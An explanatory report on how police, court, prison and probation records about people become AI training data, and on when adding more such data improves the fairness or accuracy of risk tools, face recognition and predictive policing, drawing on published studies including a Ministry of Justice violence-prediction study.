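# Privacy limits on training data about people in the criminal legal system

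## What do police, courts and prisons record about people, and how does it become training data?

The criminal legal system consists of police forces, prosecutors, courts, probation services, jails and prisons. These institutions keep records about the people they suspect, try and imprison, and about victims, witnesses and people who report crimes. Officials make these records to run cases, but developers increasingly use them as training data, the examples from which they set an AI model's parameters (its adjustable numbers). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024) described a field that still relied mostly on conventional statistics, though image recognition and text-generating systems were arriving fast.

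When a model is inaccurate or produces harsher results for one group than another, people often propose giving it more data. In the criminal legal system, that means more data about people who mostly had little choice about appearing in the records. Deciding when the gain is too small, or the intrusion too great, to justify adding data requires some knowledge of what the records contain.

### One case, from the street to probation

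A police officer in Birmingham stops Daniel, a hypothetical 23-year-old, after a woman nearby reports that someone has just taken her phone by force. Daniel roughly fits her description. The officer searches him and must make a record whatever the result. Under *Transparent*, the College of Policing's professional guidance on stop and search in England and Wales, the record includes the time and place, what the officer was looking for, the legal basis for the search, the officers' identities, and Daniel's ethnicity as he defines it, plus the officer's own perception if that differs. Daniel need not give his name. West Midlands Police officers fill in the record on a phone app with fields for name, address and date of birth, and enter a physical description if the person declines to give details. The guidance also asks for body camera footage of both the search and the lead-up to it, which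 should also capture Daniel's friend, a shopkeeper in a doorway and passers-by. Each force decides how long to keep the video.

The officer finds the phone and arrests him. The search record joins the custody record at the police station, where staff take his photograph (the custody image), his fingerprints and a DNA sample. Zilka, Sargeant and Weller (2022) surveyed the British systems in *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* and found that the 43 forces of England and Wales have no shared system for collecting data. National standards govern how a force records a crime, but as far as the researchers could tell, each force decides what else to record. A dataset that pools records from different forces will therefore be uneven in what it covers.

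Prosecutors charge Daniel with robbery, and the charge goes into a digital case system they share with the courts. A magistrate decides whether he waits for trial in custody. A jury convicts him, the court records its judgment, and the judge asks for a report before sentencing him. A probation officer interviews Daniel and completes a long risk questionnaire, the Offender Assessment System (OASys). The report also includes statistical scores, including the Offender Group Reconviction Score, which is based on a few fixed facts such as age, gender and criminal history.

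The prison adds disciplinary findings, courses attended and recordings of his phone calls, which also capture his mother's voice. After his release, a probation officer logs the appointments he keeps and misses. If a court convicts him again within two years, that conviction may be the most useful entry in his file to a model builder, because risk tools are trained to predict that kind of event.

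By now the file also includes many other people, among them the woman he robbed, with her account of what happened. Some British tools score victims directly. Zilka and colleagues list a police checklist for domestic abuse and stalking cases, a London database of suspected gang members with a "victim score" beside each person's "harm score", and a tool in Avon and Somerset that predicts who will become a victim of crime. Friends and relatives enter through other people's answers, without being asked themselves. The *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, by the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, researchers and civil society groups, quotes a question from one American questionnaire: "How many of your friends/acquaintances have ever been arrested?"

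Police can also keep records of people they never charge. The solicitor Iain Gould, in *Big Brother can't watch what he can't see* (2026), describes a man whom police wrongly arrested in 2021 after someone attacked him on a night out. They released him and took no further action, but kept his photograph. Police in another part of England later searched the collection containing that photograph for a burglar's face, and so compared him with the suspect.

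### Three kinds of model

A risk assessment tool estimates the chance of a future event, such as a new conviction or a missed court date. The simplest ones just add up points. Many others use logistic regression, which fits in one line:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is a fact about the person, such as age or number of earlier convictions, and each b is a weight. Training means choosing the weights so that the probabilities match what happened to a large group of people in the past as closely as possible. Daniel's score therefore depends on his own facts and on what happened to strangers with similar facts. A cut-off then converts the probability into a label such as "low" or "high".

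American agencies use risk assessment tools in decisions on pretrial release, sentencing, prison placement and supervision. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, some tools take fewer than ten inputs and others more than a hundred, with a long-term trend toward fewer. Their risk labels also suggest more certainty than the results support. In one state's comparison of several pretrial tools, between a sixth and a quarter of the people with the highest possible score were later arrested for a violent offence.

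Face recognition software finds the face in a photograph, converts it into a string of numbers called a template, and computes a similarity score between that template and others. A one-to-one comparison checks whether a person is who they say they are. A one-to-many search compares an unknown face (the probe) with a stored collection (the gallery) and returns a list of candidates. The FBI's system covers more than 67 million arrest photos, and the bureau uses face recognition to search for victims and witnesses as well as suspects. A system generally works best on faces that resemble those in its training data.

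The newest tools are language models, which learn patterns from very large amounts of text and can read, summarise or write documents. Stanley's *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2026) names Axon's Draft One as the most prominent example. Draft One turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a first draft of the police report. Officers in several New Jersey towns now rely on AI for their incident reports, according to News From The States' *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations* (2026). Other AI models analyse the footage itself. Research described in Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (2026) found that in one out of four cases, models could not identify basic details, such as whether an officer had handcuffed someone or drawn a gun.

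AI models that write police reports also change the records available as training data. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* notes that prosecutors, courts, insurers and crime statisticians all work from these reports. The memo describes a Carnegie Mellon University research project in which the input for one assault case indicated only that nobody had taken the victim to a medical facility, but the AI wrote that the victim had refused to go. In a separate editing exercise, police officers with no training for the task missed many planted errors. Once an officer signs a report containing such an error, it becomes part of the record, and a later model may learn from it.

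### Training, testing and live use

Daniel's custody image can serve three purposes. In training, a developer uses it, along with many others, to adjust the model until two pictures of the same person yield similar templates. If the developer then deletes the picture, its small influence on the model's parameters remains. In testing, someone runs a finished model on the picture and counts the mistakes, without changing the model. In live use, the picture sits in a gallery, and an officer's search may return it as a possible match. Adding pictures to the gallery doesn't change the model either, but only live use can put Daniel directly on a list of suspects.

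Live use is the most visible of these. British police can search about 19 million custody images in the Police National Database and run around 25,000 face searches a month, according to the UK government's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of the face-search software.

Developers hold some examples back from training to test a model, because it can fit the quirks of its training examples and then fail on anyone new. This test data may still be personal data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known public trials of face recognition, and the main dataset in NIST (2020) held 26.6 million photos of 12.3 million people. Testers need photos of people from different demographic groups to measure whether an algorithm makes more errors for some groups than others. The British test found that the police algorithm returned the right person in over 99%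 of searches when that person was in the gallery, but that in some circumstances it was more likely to wrongly include people from certain demographic groups. The Home Office has since bought a replacement.

NIST distributed a much smaller collection, Special Database 18, for both the "development and testing" of systems that identify mugshots. It contains 3,248 police photographs. Keegan (2023), in *Special Database 18*, counted 1,573 people in it, including 175 who were minors when police photographed them. Two of the minors were twelve. The FBI had supplied the photographs in the 1990s and had confirmed that everyone in them was dead and had a "criminal record". NIST could not say whether that meant a conviction or only an arrest. As far as it knew, nobody had told the people or their families about the database. One academic group used the photographs for a different purpose, to try to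 infer "criminal tendency" from faces. The publisher later retracted the group's paper because the group had not sought ethics approval. NIST paused distribution after Keegan asked about the children.

Live use of a language model can also produce training data. If an officer pastes a witness statement into a free chatbot and the provider trains on what users type, the statement becomes training data. The Federation of American Scientists warns that the model may later reveal it to somebody else.

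### Four ways to expand a dataset

"More data" can mean several things, and they intrude on people in different ways.

An agency can add people to a database by merging in another system. The Police National Database recently took in the national firearms licensing system, which added people the police know only because they applied to own a gun.

The British Risk of Serious Recidivism score has a short version that uses fixed facts, such as criminal history. For non-sexual violence, it also has a longer version that adds circumstances that can change. Zilka and colleagues report that the longer version predicts better, but it requires a more searching inquiry into the person's life.

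Police can keep records longer, which requires no new contact with anyone. In 2012 the High Court in London found it unlawful for police to treat custody images of unconvicted people the same way as those of convicted people. Forces still hold millions of images of people who were never charged, according to Computer Weekly's *UK police continue to hold millions of custody images unlawfully*. Officially, a force keeps an image only where that is necessary and proportionate, and a person may apply for deletion, as the Home Office minister Sarah Jones told Parliament (*Police Custody*, 2026).

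Police can also expand how they use existing records. Germany's federal police, for example, gave 4.8 million face images to a research institute for software tests, according to heise online's *Facial recognition*. This kind of expansion is easy to overlook because the number of records stays the same.

### What accuracy measures

Suppose a risk tool sorts 1,000 people leaving prison, and its developers check two years later which of them the police have arrested again. All the counts are invented.

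| | Arrested again | Not arrested again | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 180 | 140 | 320 |
| Not flagged | 120 | 560 | 680 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of people the tool classified correctly, which is 180 plus 560 out of 1,000, or 74%. A tool that flagged nobody would score 70%. The false positive rate is the share of people who were not arrested but were flagged anyway, which is 140 out of 700, or 20%. For those 140 people, the flag may mean closer supervision or a longer wait for release, and the overall accuracy figure doesn't show how many of them there are. The false positive rate can also differ between groups when accuracy is the same, so researchers who study fairness usually want both numbers for each group.

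Both numbers are based on arrests. The tool's users want to know who will commit another crime, but no dataset contains that, so arrest serves as a proxy outcome, a recorded event that stands in for conduct nobody observed. Suppose that 70 of the 560 people in the bottom row committed an offence and nobody caught them, and that 30 of the 180 in the top row had done nothing when police arrested them. Measured against what people did, accuracy falls from 74% to 64%, and the false positive rate rises from 20% to about 26%. The developers would see no sign of this, because their test data has the same gaps as their training data.

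Such gaps affect some groups more than others. The Partnership on AI gives the example of marijuana possession, for which American police arrest Black people far more often than white people, although the two groups use the drug at similar rates. A tool trained on those arrests partly learns where police look for crime. Using a different proxy for offending changes the error but doesn't remove it. The British reconviction score predicts "proven re-offending", which excludes arrests and cases still awaiting prosecution. This avoids counting some innocent people as reoffenders, but it also misses more people who did reoffend.

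## When could more data make a model fairer or more accurate?

A model sometimes makes more mistakes about one group because its developers had too few examples of that group. In that case, adding people to the dataset can help. Most methods for making a model fairer instead impose a constraint, such as equal false positive rates for two groups, and the model often meets it by getting worse for the group it used to serve better. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) argue in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* that this is hard to justify in medicine or criminal justice, where any extra error can do serious damage. Better data can reduce errors for the worse-served group without increasing them for anyone else.

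The argument for collecting more data is serious, and privacy doesn't automatically outweigh it. A person whom a tool wrongly rates "high risk" may lose months of freedom, and refusing to collect data leaves that error uncorrected. The argument is strongest where developers can trust the label, meaning the recorded answer that a model learns to reproduce. Fingerprints can settle whether two custody photographs show the same person, so adding photographs of a group with few in the dataset gives a face recognition model more correct examples. Labels for reoffending are harder to trust because nobody can check in the same way whether a person with no new arrest committed another crime.

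### Bias, variance and noise

Chen and colleagues start by measuring a model's error separately for each group. They proved that a group's expected error is the sum of three parts:

error = noise + bias + variance

Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh random sample of the same size. Variance is the error that comes from the predictions changing between samples. Bias is the error that remains because the typical prediction differs from the best one that anybody could make from the same facts. Noise is the error of that best prediction, which exists because people with identical files go on to do different things. (For yes-or-no predictions the sum needs weights, since an unstable model is sometimes right by luck where its typical answer is wrong.)

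The gap between groups A and B splits in the same way:

gap = | (noise A − noise B) + (bias A − bias B) + (variance A − variance B) |

Adding people to the dataset reduces a model's variance but does little about its bias. Reducing bias requires a more flexible model and perhaps no new data. For example, a logistic regression that subtracts the same amount for every year of age can't represent a risk that falls steeply until 30 and then levels off. If one group is mostly under 30 and the other mostly over 30, the model will fit one of them badly no matter how many people it is trained on.

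Developers can reduce noise only by learning something new and relevant about each person. A court file may show that two defendants missed a hearing but not that one fled and the other had no way to get there. If such missing facts matter more in one group, that group has more noise. Chen and colleagues proved that developers can then equalise errors between the groups only by adding new information or by deliberately making predictions worse for somebody.

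They also suggested looking for the groups in which the gap is largest. In American census data, their model failed to identify 41% of high-earning women in managerial jobs as high earners, compared with 16% of high-earning men in those jobs. The gap was much smaller in other occupations. A likely reason is that the job categories were too coarse to distinguish well-paid women managers from the rest. That finding supports collecting one more fact about one group of people, rather than more data in general.

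An agency can do part of this diagnosis with records it already has. It can retrain the model on smaller and smaller samples and see how quickly each group's error rises. If the error barely changes, adding more people's records probably won't help much. Separating noise from bias is harder, particularly when a file contains many facts. Comparing groups also requires knowing which group each person belongs to, which raises its own privacy question.

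### How far more people can close a gap

A learning curve shows how error falls as the number of training examples, n, grows. Chen and colleagues used the form

error = α × n^(−β) + δ

where α and β describe how fast the error falls and δ is the floor, made up of noise and any bias that unlimited data would leave. A simple version is error = floor + 1/√n.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 people from group A and 400 from group B, and both groups have an error floor of 0.20. A's error is 0.21 and B's is 0.25. The table shows what happens when developers add people only from group B, and what changes if B's floor is 0.24.

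| People in group B | B's error (floor 0.20) | Gap from A | B's error (floor 0.24) | Gap from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.250 | 0.040 | 0.290 | 0.080 |
| 1,600 | 0.225 | 0.015 | 0.265 | 0.055 |
| 6,400 | 0.2125 | 0.0025 | 0.2525 | 0.0425 |
| No limit | 0.200 | 0.010 in B's favour | 0.240 | 0.030 |

With equal floors, adding the first 1,200 people cuts the gap by 0.025, but adding the next 4,800 cuts it by only another 0.0125. With the higher floor, the gap stays at 0.03 or above however many people are added, as long as A stays the same.

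It also matters whom the developers add. If the floors are equal, quadrupling both groups adds 31,200 people and reduces the gap from 0.04 to 0.02, while adding 1,200 people to group B alone reduces it to 0.015. The larger expansion makes predictions for group A slightly more accurate, but it narrows the gap less and exposes 26 times as many people.

The formula assumes that a model learns about each group only from that group's own members, which is often too pessimistic. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed a disadvantaged group from the training data in stages, until none were left, and then tested the model on both groups. Using a dataset from COMPAS, a commercial American risk assessment tool, they measured the gap between Black and white defendants in how often the model correctly predicted that someone would not reoffend.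 The gap was 0.17 with all the Black defendants in the training data and 0.16 with none of them. Complete removal significantly widened the gap between groups in only two of eight comparisons, which also covered income, credit and medical images.

Presumably, facts such as age and earlier arrests predict a new arrest in about the same way for both groups, so the model can learn the pattern from either. Dataset size can still matter a lot. Chen and colleagues measured a 40% fall in one gap when they increased an income dataset from 1,000 people to 10,000. But a group's small share of the records is weak evidence that adding more of its members would help.

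Even unlimited data would not remove some unfairness. When groups have different recorded rates of reoffending, an imperfect tool can't both give its scores the same meaning in every group and make errors at the same rates in every group. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (Buyl and De Bie, 2022) traces much of the dispute over COMPAS to this conflict. Critics pointed to its higher false positive rate for Black defendants, and defenders replied that defendants with the same score had similar recorded reoffending rates whatever their race.

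### When the record is wrong

Chen and colleagues explicitly left incorrect labels out of their analysis. That may be a small omission for face recognition, but it is a large one for risk tools, because the floor in a learning curve is the lowest possible error in predicting the *record*, and the formula has no term for the difference between the record and what people did.

Suppose that in each of two groups, 20% of people commit one offence and the rest commit none. If police record 25% of the offences in the first group and 50% in the second, the records show 5% of the first group offending and 10% of the second.

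With 400 people in each group, chance alone could plausibly put those figures anywhere from about 3% to 7% for the first group and 7% to 13% for the second, so an analyst might hesitate to call the groups different. With 40,000 people in each, the figures would be very close to 5% and 10%, and the analyst would be almost certain that the second group offends twice as often. The additional data makes a false conclusion more convincing, and testing on data with the same gaps wouldn't reveal the mistake.

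In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) apply this reasoning to COMPAS. They accept that it may predict re-arrest equally well for Black and white people, but argue that it is biased as a measure of reoffending and that a larger sample would not fix this. In the COMPAS data, they found a gap of 12% to 19% in recorded reoffending between otherwise similar Black and white people, depending on the method. Standard models trained on the data then widened the disparity. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai think biased arrests probably explain the gap in the data, partly because other studies of policing have found gaps of similar size. They acknowledge that this is not conclusive. A gap in arrests could also reflect a real difference in conduct, and researchers can't separate the two using arrest data alone.

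Their article also makes a good argument for larger datasets. Judges mostly want to know about violent crime, but arrests for violence are rare, so developers often train models on arrests for any offense. If 3% of people are re-arrested for violence, a sample of 400 contains about 12 examples, and one of 40,000 contains about 1,200. A larger sample can therefore let developers train on arrests for violence instead, which is closer to what judges want to know. The model would still be predicting arrests, but it would no longer rate people as dangerous because they are likely to be caught with drugs.

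Ceccon and colleagues tested the effect of bad labels by changing some of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable. Changing 20% of those favourable labels raised the gap between men and women in an income dataset from 0.08 to 0.21. With that many wrong labels, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data often produced a slightly smaller gap than including it, although most of these differences could have been due to chance.

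The COMPAS data were an exception. Changing labels had no significant effect, and leaving Black defendants out didn't help. Ceccon and colleagues link this to how poorly the other facts in the file reveal a defendant's race, since the harm falls on both groups when a model can't easily distinguish them. The researchers added errors to the training labels and then scored the model against the original labels, which were themselves records of reoffending, so the experiment can't show how far those original labels were already wrong.

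### Why extra facts can mislead

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) showed in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that adding facts about each person can make a model worse when the label is a flawed stand-in for the real outcome. This is counterintuitive because a model can give a useless fact no weight, so adding facts seems safer than adding people.

Imagine two men, each with four arrests last year. Police catch half of all offences in the first man's district and a quarter in the second man's. The same arrest record therefore suggests more offending by the second man. If offending varies between people in the same way in both districts (say, a gamma distribution with a mean of four offences a year and a shape of two), the best forecast for next year is:

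| | Expected offences | Expected arrests |
|---|---|---|
| First man, heavily policed district | 6 | 3 |
| Second man, lightly policed district | 8 | 2 |

A model that predicts arrests and uses the district as an input ranks the first man as the higher risk. He is more likely to be arrested, but not more likely to commit a crime. Without the district, the model would give both men the same score, which is closer to the truth about crime.

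Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that, in general, developers should leave a fact out of a model if, among people who are otherwise alike in the data, it is associated with a higher rate of the recorded outcome but a lower rate of the real one, or the reverse. They tested this on 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county, using real re-arrests and simulated offending. A model with only age and earlier arrests predicted the simulated crimes better than one that also included local policing, as long as people in heavily policed areas were assumed to offend less than others with the same age and arrest record. Including local policing improved the predictions when the researchers assumed that people in those areas offended sufficiently more.

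So the right choice depends on something the police records don't contain. The researchers also proved that extra facts remain useful when errors in the label are random and unrelated to the facts in the file. Arrest errors are unlikely to meet that condition, because they depend on where officers patrol.

### Police patrols and feedback loops

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen so that police can send patrols there. If officers then record crimes that they would otherwise have missed, those records go back into the software and raise the next forecast for that area. The dataset grows every day, but the forecasts partly determine which crimes are recorded in it.

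In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested PredPol, a well-known predictive policing program, on drug crime in Oakland, California. PredPol adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks, so each recorded crime temporarily raises the crime forecast for its area. Lum and Isaac gave the algorithm police records from 2010 and 2011 and compared the results with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on census and health survey data. According to The Markup's (2021) summary, the algorithm would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys show similar drug use across races. When Lum and Isaac simulated officers finding additional crime in the targeted places, the algorithm recommended those places more strongly.

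Lum answered critics in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. Some had pointed out that people don't always use drugs at home, and that PredPol's makers don't forecast drug crime. Lum replied that much drug use does happen in homes, and that drug crime was a useful test because health surveys provide a separate measure of it. She added that the feedback loop doesn't depend on the estimate of where drug users live. Even a representative dataset becomes unrepresentative if officers keep adding records from the places the algorithm picks.

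In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) proved a version of this with a simple model. An urn contains red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day someone draws a ball, returns it, and sends the only officer to the area it represents. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

Suppose a visit to area A finds a crime 10% of the time and a visit to area B finds one 11% of the time. A fair split would give A about 48% of the patrols, but in the urn model B eventually gets all of them. If the crime rates are identical, the final split depends on the starting balls and early luck. Waiting longer adds data without moving the estimate towards the truth.

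Real systems also use residents' crime reports, which help a great deal if they are accurate. When reports and patrol discoveries have equal weight, the formula from Ensign and colleagues gives A about 46% of the patrols, close to the correct 48%. The dramatic result therefore applies to data that come only from patrols, such as many drug arrests.

Residents' reports have gaps too. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, describe an earlier simulation of Bogotá in which the model predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims seldom went to the police, regardless of how much crime those districts had. People there would get too little protection.

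Semsar and colleagues also simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore, and their results complicate the case against predictive policing. They compared PredPol with hot spots policing, an older practice that sends officers to places with many recent crimes. Both methods developed feedback loops. PredPol was more accurate in seven of eight scenarios and usually fairer between Black and White neighbourhoods, although the researchers warn that its bias tended to grow faster and could exceed that of hot spots policing in a longer simulation. In some scenarios, the feedback loop sent too many officers to White neighbourhoods. The simulation treated the city's recorded crimes as all the crime there was, so it measured only the distortion that patrols added during the simulation, not any already in the records.

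There is less evidence from real patrols. In a randomised trial in Los Angeles, which PredPol's developers helped to run, the racial makeup of arrests did not differ significantly between days when the algorithm chose the hot spots and days when human analysts did. Semsar and colleagues note that the trial did not examine the effects of long-term use. It also compared the algorithm with analysts, who may have had the same bias.

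Ensign and colleagues proposed a remedy that discards some of the data. If the officer visits A on 90 days and B on 10, and finds a crime on one visit in five, the log will contain 18 crimes in A and 2 in B. Dropping 90% of A's records and 10% of B's leaves an average of 1.8 for each, which correctly reflects equal crime. In their simulations, this brought patrols close to the right split. The remedy depends on officers finding crime in proportion to how much there is, and the researchers say it may fail otherwise.

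Risk assessment tools may have a related problem, because developers can observe whether someone reoffends only if a judge or parole board releases that person. If judges and boards keep certain people in custody because of a tool's high scores, later datasets will contain few examples of what such people do after release, and adding data on more released people won't make up for the missing examples.

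### An experiment with unrecorded offences

In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023), Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues tried to measure how much selective arrests distort risk scores. They randomly sampled 10,000 people from records in Harris County, Texas, and calculated four scores for each. One was an earlier version of the British reconviction score in Daniel's probation report, and the other three came from American pretrial tools.

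Among people of similar age, the same sex and a similar arrest history, Black people scored higher than white people by 0.5% to 2.8% of each tool's range. The difference looks modest, but the comparison assumes that similar arrest histories mean similar conduct.

The researchers then used national surveys to estimate how often an offence leads to an arrest. Some surveys asked people about their own drug use and drunk driving, and others asked victims about crimes against them. Dividing arrests by the arrest rate gives an estimate of all offences:

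offences = arrests ÷ arrest rate

They randomly assigned the unrecorded offences to people in the sample, giving more to those with more arrests, then compared Black and white people with similar *total* offending. The gap rose to between 4.5 and 10.7 points.

Suppose an offence leads to arrest 25% of the time when a white person commits it and 50% of the time when a Black person does. After eight offences each, the white person will have two arrests on average and the Black person four. A tool that counts arrests will then tend to give the Black person a higher score for the same conduct.

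In a further test, Zilka and colleagues multiplied the estimated arrest rates for Black people but left everyone's arrests and risk scores unchanged. A higher arrest rate means fewer unrecorded offences for each arrest, so the researchers now matched Black people with white people who had fewer arrests and lower scores than before.

| Score | Estimated rates | Rates × 2 | Rates × 3 | Rates × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
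| New arrest (Public Safety Assessment) | 7.1 | 8.5 | 11.1 | 14.2 |
| New violent arrest (Public Safety Assessment) | 4.7 | 6.1 | 7.7 | 9.7 |
| British reconviction score | 4.5 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Virginia pretrial tool | 10.7 | 11.3 | 14.3 | 18.2 |

*Black–white gap in percentage points of each score's range, after matching on estimated offending.*

Multiplying the rates by five roughly doubled the gaps. The researchers call these results highly artificial and note that the larger multipliers may have left fewer people to match. They did not retrain any of the tools, so the test shows how sensitive a comparison of scores is to unequal arrest rates but is not direct evidence of what a larger training set would do.

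The main result also has weaknesses. It relies on applying national arrest rates to a single county, and nobody knows how unrecorded offences are distributed among people with arrest records. The Black–white gap persisted when the researchers varied their assumptions, but the results for Hispanic people changed too much to support a firm conclusion.

### Can better labels or surveys correct the record?

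Instead of using arrest records as they are, developers could look for a better label. In American healthcare, researchers found that a program had used medical spending as a stand-in for illness, which underestimated the needs of Black patients. They could replace the label because they could also measure illness directly. Most offences can't be measured directly, and convictions are not a better label because they miss even more offences than arrests do.

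*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) suggests checking whether a conclusion holds across several outcomes, such as re-arrest and missed court dates. Agreement is reassuring to the extent that the outcomes have different flaws. If two outcomes both depend on where police patrol, they could support the same wrong conclusion.

Surveys can supply the missing recording rates. In the earlier example, dividing the recorded 5% and 10% by recording rates of 25% and 50% gives the correct answer, 20% for both groups. But the result is sensitive to errors in the recording rates. If the survey put the second group's rate at 40% instead of 50%, its corrected figure would be 25%, and the false gap between the groups would still be five percentage points. The calculation also assumes that every recorded offence really happened and that the survey reached the right people.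 Household surveys miss many people who are homeless or in prison, and victims can't always identify who harmed them. Even a perfect survey would correct only the group rates, because it can't show which people committed the unrecorded offences.

The remaining option is to build an assumption about the errors into the model. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that a fairness constraint can do this. They reason that if biased arrests have pushed the predictions for two groups apart, bringing them back together may make them more accurate about crime. That holds if similar Black and white people offend at similar rates. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say they know of no evidence that Black people offend at significantly higher rates, but they also say that reliable figures on who commits crimes don't exist. This weakens their first point, because those figures could confirm equal offending. Zanger-Tishler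 and colleagues more cautiously recommend that developers simulate the true outcome under many plausible assumptions and check whether they would still choose the same facts. They also suggest measuring the true outcome for a small group where possible, even if the group is too small for training.

Researchers still use re-arrest because they have little else. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) describes a test of whether a tool such as COMPAS does more than pick out young defendants. The test checks whether the tool's scores predict re-arrest better than they predict being under 25. The paper treats re-arrest as the legitimate target for its demonstration, but explicitly does not advocate building predictive models on it.

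## How much has adding data improved predictions in practice?

In 2021 the British prime minister asked the Ministry of Justice whether probation staff could better predict serious violence if police shared more data with them. The ministry's analysts combined six sets of records and measured how much some of them improved predictions. *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues, 2025) reported that prison records helped a little and local police records made no detectable difference. This is a fairly direct test of whether richer records improve predictions, although the part using police records was small.

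### The Ministry of Justice study

The analysts started with people on the prison and probation caseload of England and Wales on 1 January 2015 who had at least one conviction and one full risk assessment. They excluded anyone who died or was deported in the next nine years, or who spent at least 90% of that time in custody. This left 274,811 people, about nine in ten of them men.

They then looked for new convictions for serious non-sexual violence up to 1 January 2024. About 4.5% of the men and 1.9% of the women had one. The analysts chose a nine-year follow-up because the outcome is rare and a shorter period would have given them fewer examples to learn from. But this meant every predictor had to come from before 2015, from older and possibly less reliable computer systems.

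The prison and probation service supplied 586 variables from three of the six sources: the probation case system, the prison database, and OASys, the long questionnaire that a probation officer completed for Daniel. The Police National Computer, which holds convictions and cautions, supplied 312 more. The last two sources, Greater Manchester Police and West Midlands Police, supplied 244 variables on matters such as dropped charges and incidents that never led to a charge. These two forces had data on only about 8% of the people in the study.

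The final dataset had more than 1,500 variables. The analysts cut these to 142 and then tried models of different sizes. A model with 40 variables did about as well as larger ones, and the tool that probation staff already use also has around 40.

The analysts compared logistic regression, XGBoost and an Explainable Boosting Machine. XGBoost combines many small decision trees. The Explainable Boosting Machine learns a separate curve for each fact and adds up the results, so a person can see how much each fact contributed to a score. The analysts preferred it because it performed about as well as XGBoost and was easier to inspect.

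### Precision and recall

Accuracy is a poor measure of a model that predicts something this rare. A tool that flagged no men would be about 95.5% accurate, while the ministry's preferred model was 93.5% accurate on the men in the test data.

Setchi and colleagues instead used two other quantities:

precision = people correctly flagged ÷ all people flagged

recall = people correctly flagged ÷ all people who had the outcome

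Lowering the cut-off for a flag raises recall, because the model flags more of the people who have the outcome it predicts, but it usually lowers precision. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every possible cut-off. The area under the curve measures how well the model ranks people, without requiring anyone to choose a cut-off.

One way to calculate the area is to go down the list from the highest score to the lowest, note the precision at each person who had the outcome, and take the average. Suppose two people out of ten are later convicted. If they rank first and fourth, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average is 0.75. If they rank fifth and tenth, the precisions are 1/5 and 2/10, and the average is 0.2. A perfect ranking gives an area of 1. In a large group, a random ranking gives an area close to the base rate, the share of people who have the outcome,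 which was 0.045 for men and 0.019 for women.

### What each addition was worth

| Model | Area under the curve | Multiple of base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Men, random ranking | 0.045 | 1.0 |
| Men, logistic regression | 0.137 | 3.0 |
| Men, XGBoost | 0.140 | 3.1 |
| Men, Explainable Boosting Machine | 0.139 | 3.1 |
| Men, the same without prison records | 0.133 | 3.0 |
| Women, Explainable Boosting Machine | 0.072 | 3.8 |

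*Scores from Setchi and colleagues. The multiples are calculated from them.*

Setchi and colleagues describe their model as "approximately 4 times" better than a random one for both men and women. Their results support that for women, but the figure for men is only 3.1. The figure for men does reach four on a different measure, since 18% of the men flagged in the test data at the cut-off they used were later convicted, which is four times the base rate.

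The published figures also give a rough idea of how the model would perform in use. Out of 10,000 men like those in the data used to build it, about 450 would later be convicted of serious violence. The model would flag around 370 men, 75 of them correctly and 295 wrongly, and would miss about 375 men who were later convicted. All three kinds of model beat the existing tool, but Setchi and colleagues give no score for that tool, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

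Prison records raised the men's score by 0.006, or about 4%. The increase was statistically significant but surprisingly small, given how strong some individual signals were. Men under 25 who had assaulted prison staff were four times as likely as the average person in the study to commit serious violence later. Presumably few men had such a record, and many of those who did already looked dangerous from their convictions. The analysts recommended adding prison incidents to future tools. This would put existing records to a new use, but a prison incident, like an arrest, enters the data only if an officer notices it and writes it down.

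Some of the improvement required no new information about anybody. The current tools use only counts that staff can work out in their heads, such as the number of earlier offences. Predictions improved when summaries of the offences also included how serious and recent they were.

Data on health and education added little to the predictions. No health variable was among the 100 most useful for men. For women, psychological problems such as depression ranked eighth, but none of the four variables about psychiatric problems reached the top 40. Setchi and colleagues couldn't tell whether health is a weak predictor of future violence or whether the data, much of it self-reported, was too poor to show a connection. They suggest collecting better data, but warn that using health records for this purpose would first need a thorough legal and ethical review.

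### Did police data fail, or was there too little of it?

Adding local police data to the existing model did not improve its score. The analysts think the police variables mostly repeated information the model already had. A separate model for men that used only local police data scored about as well as the one with every source, though with much wider error bars. Both results make sense if police and national records describe much the same criminal history, since either could then be used for prediction and adding the other would help little. Consistent with this, the most useful police variables were mostly about age, arrests, weapons and earlier violence.

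But the police data covered only about 23,000 people. If they had convictions at the same rate as everyone else, about 1,000 of them committed serious violence during the study. The margin of error for the full group of men was about ±0.002. Since margins of error shrink with the square root of the sample size, the margin for 8% of the group would be roughly ±0.007. That is larger than the whole gain from prison records, so the study could easily have missed a gain of the same size from police data.

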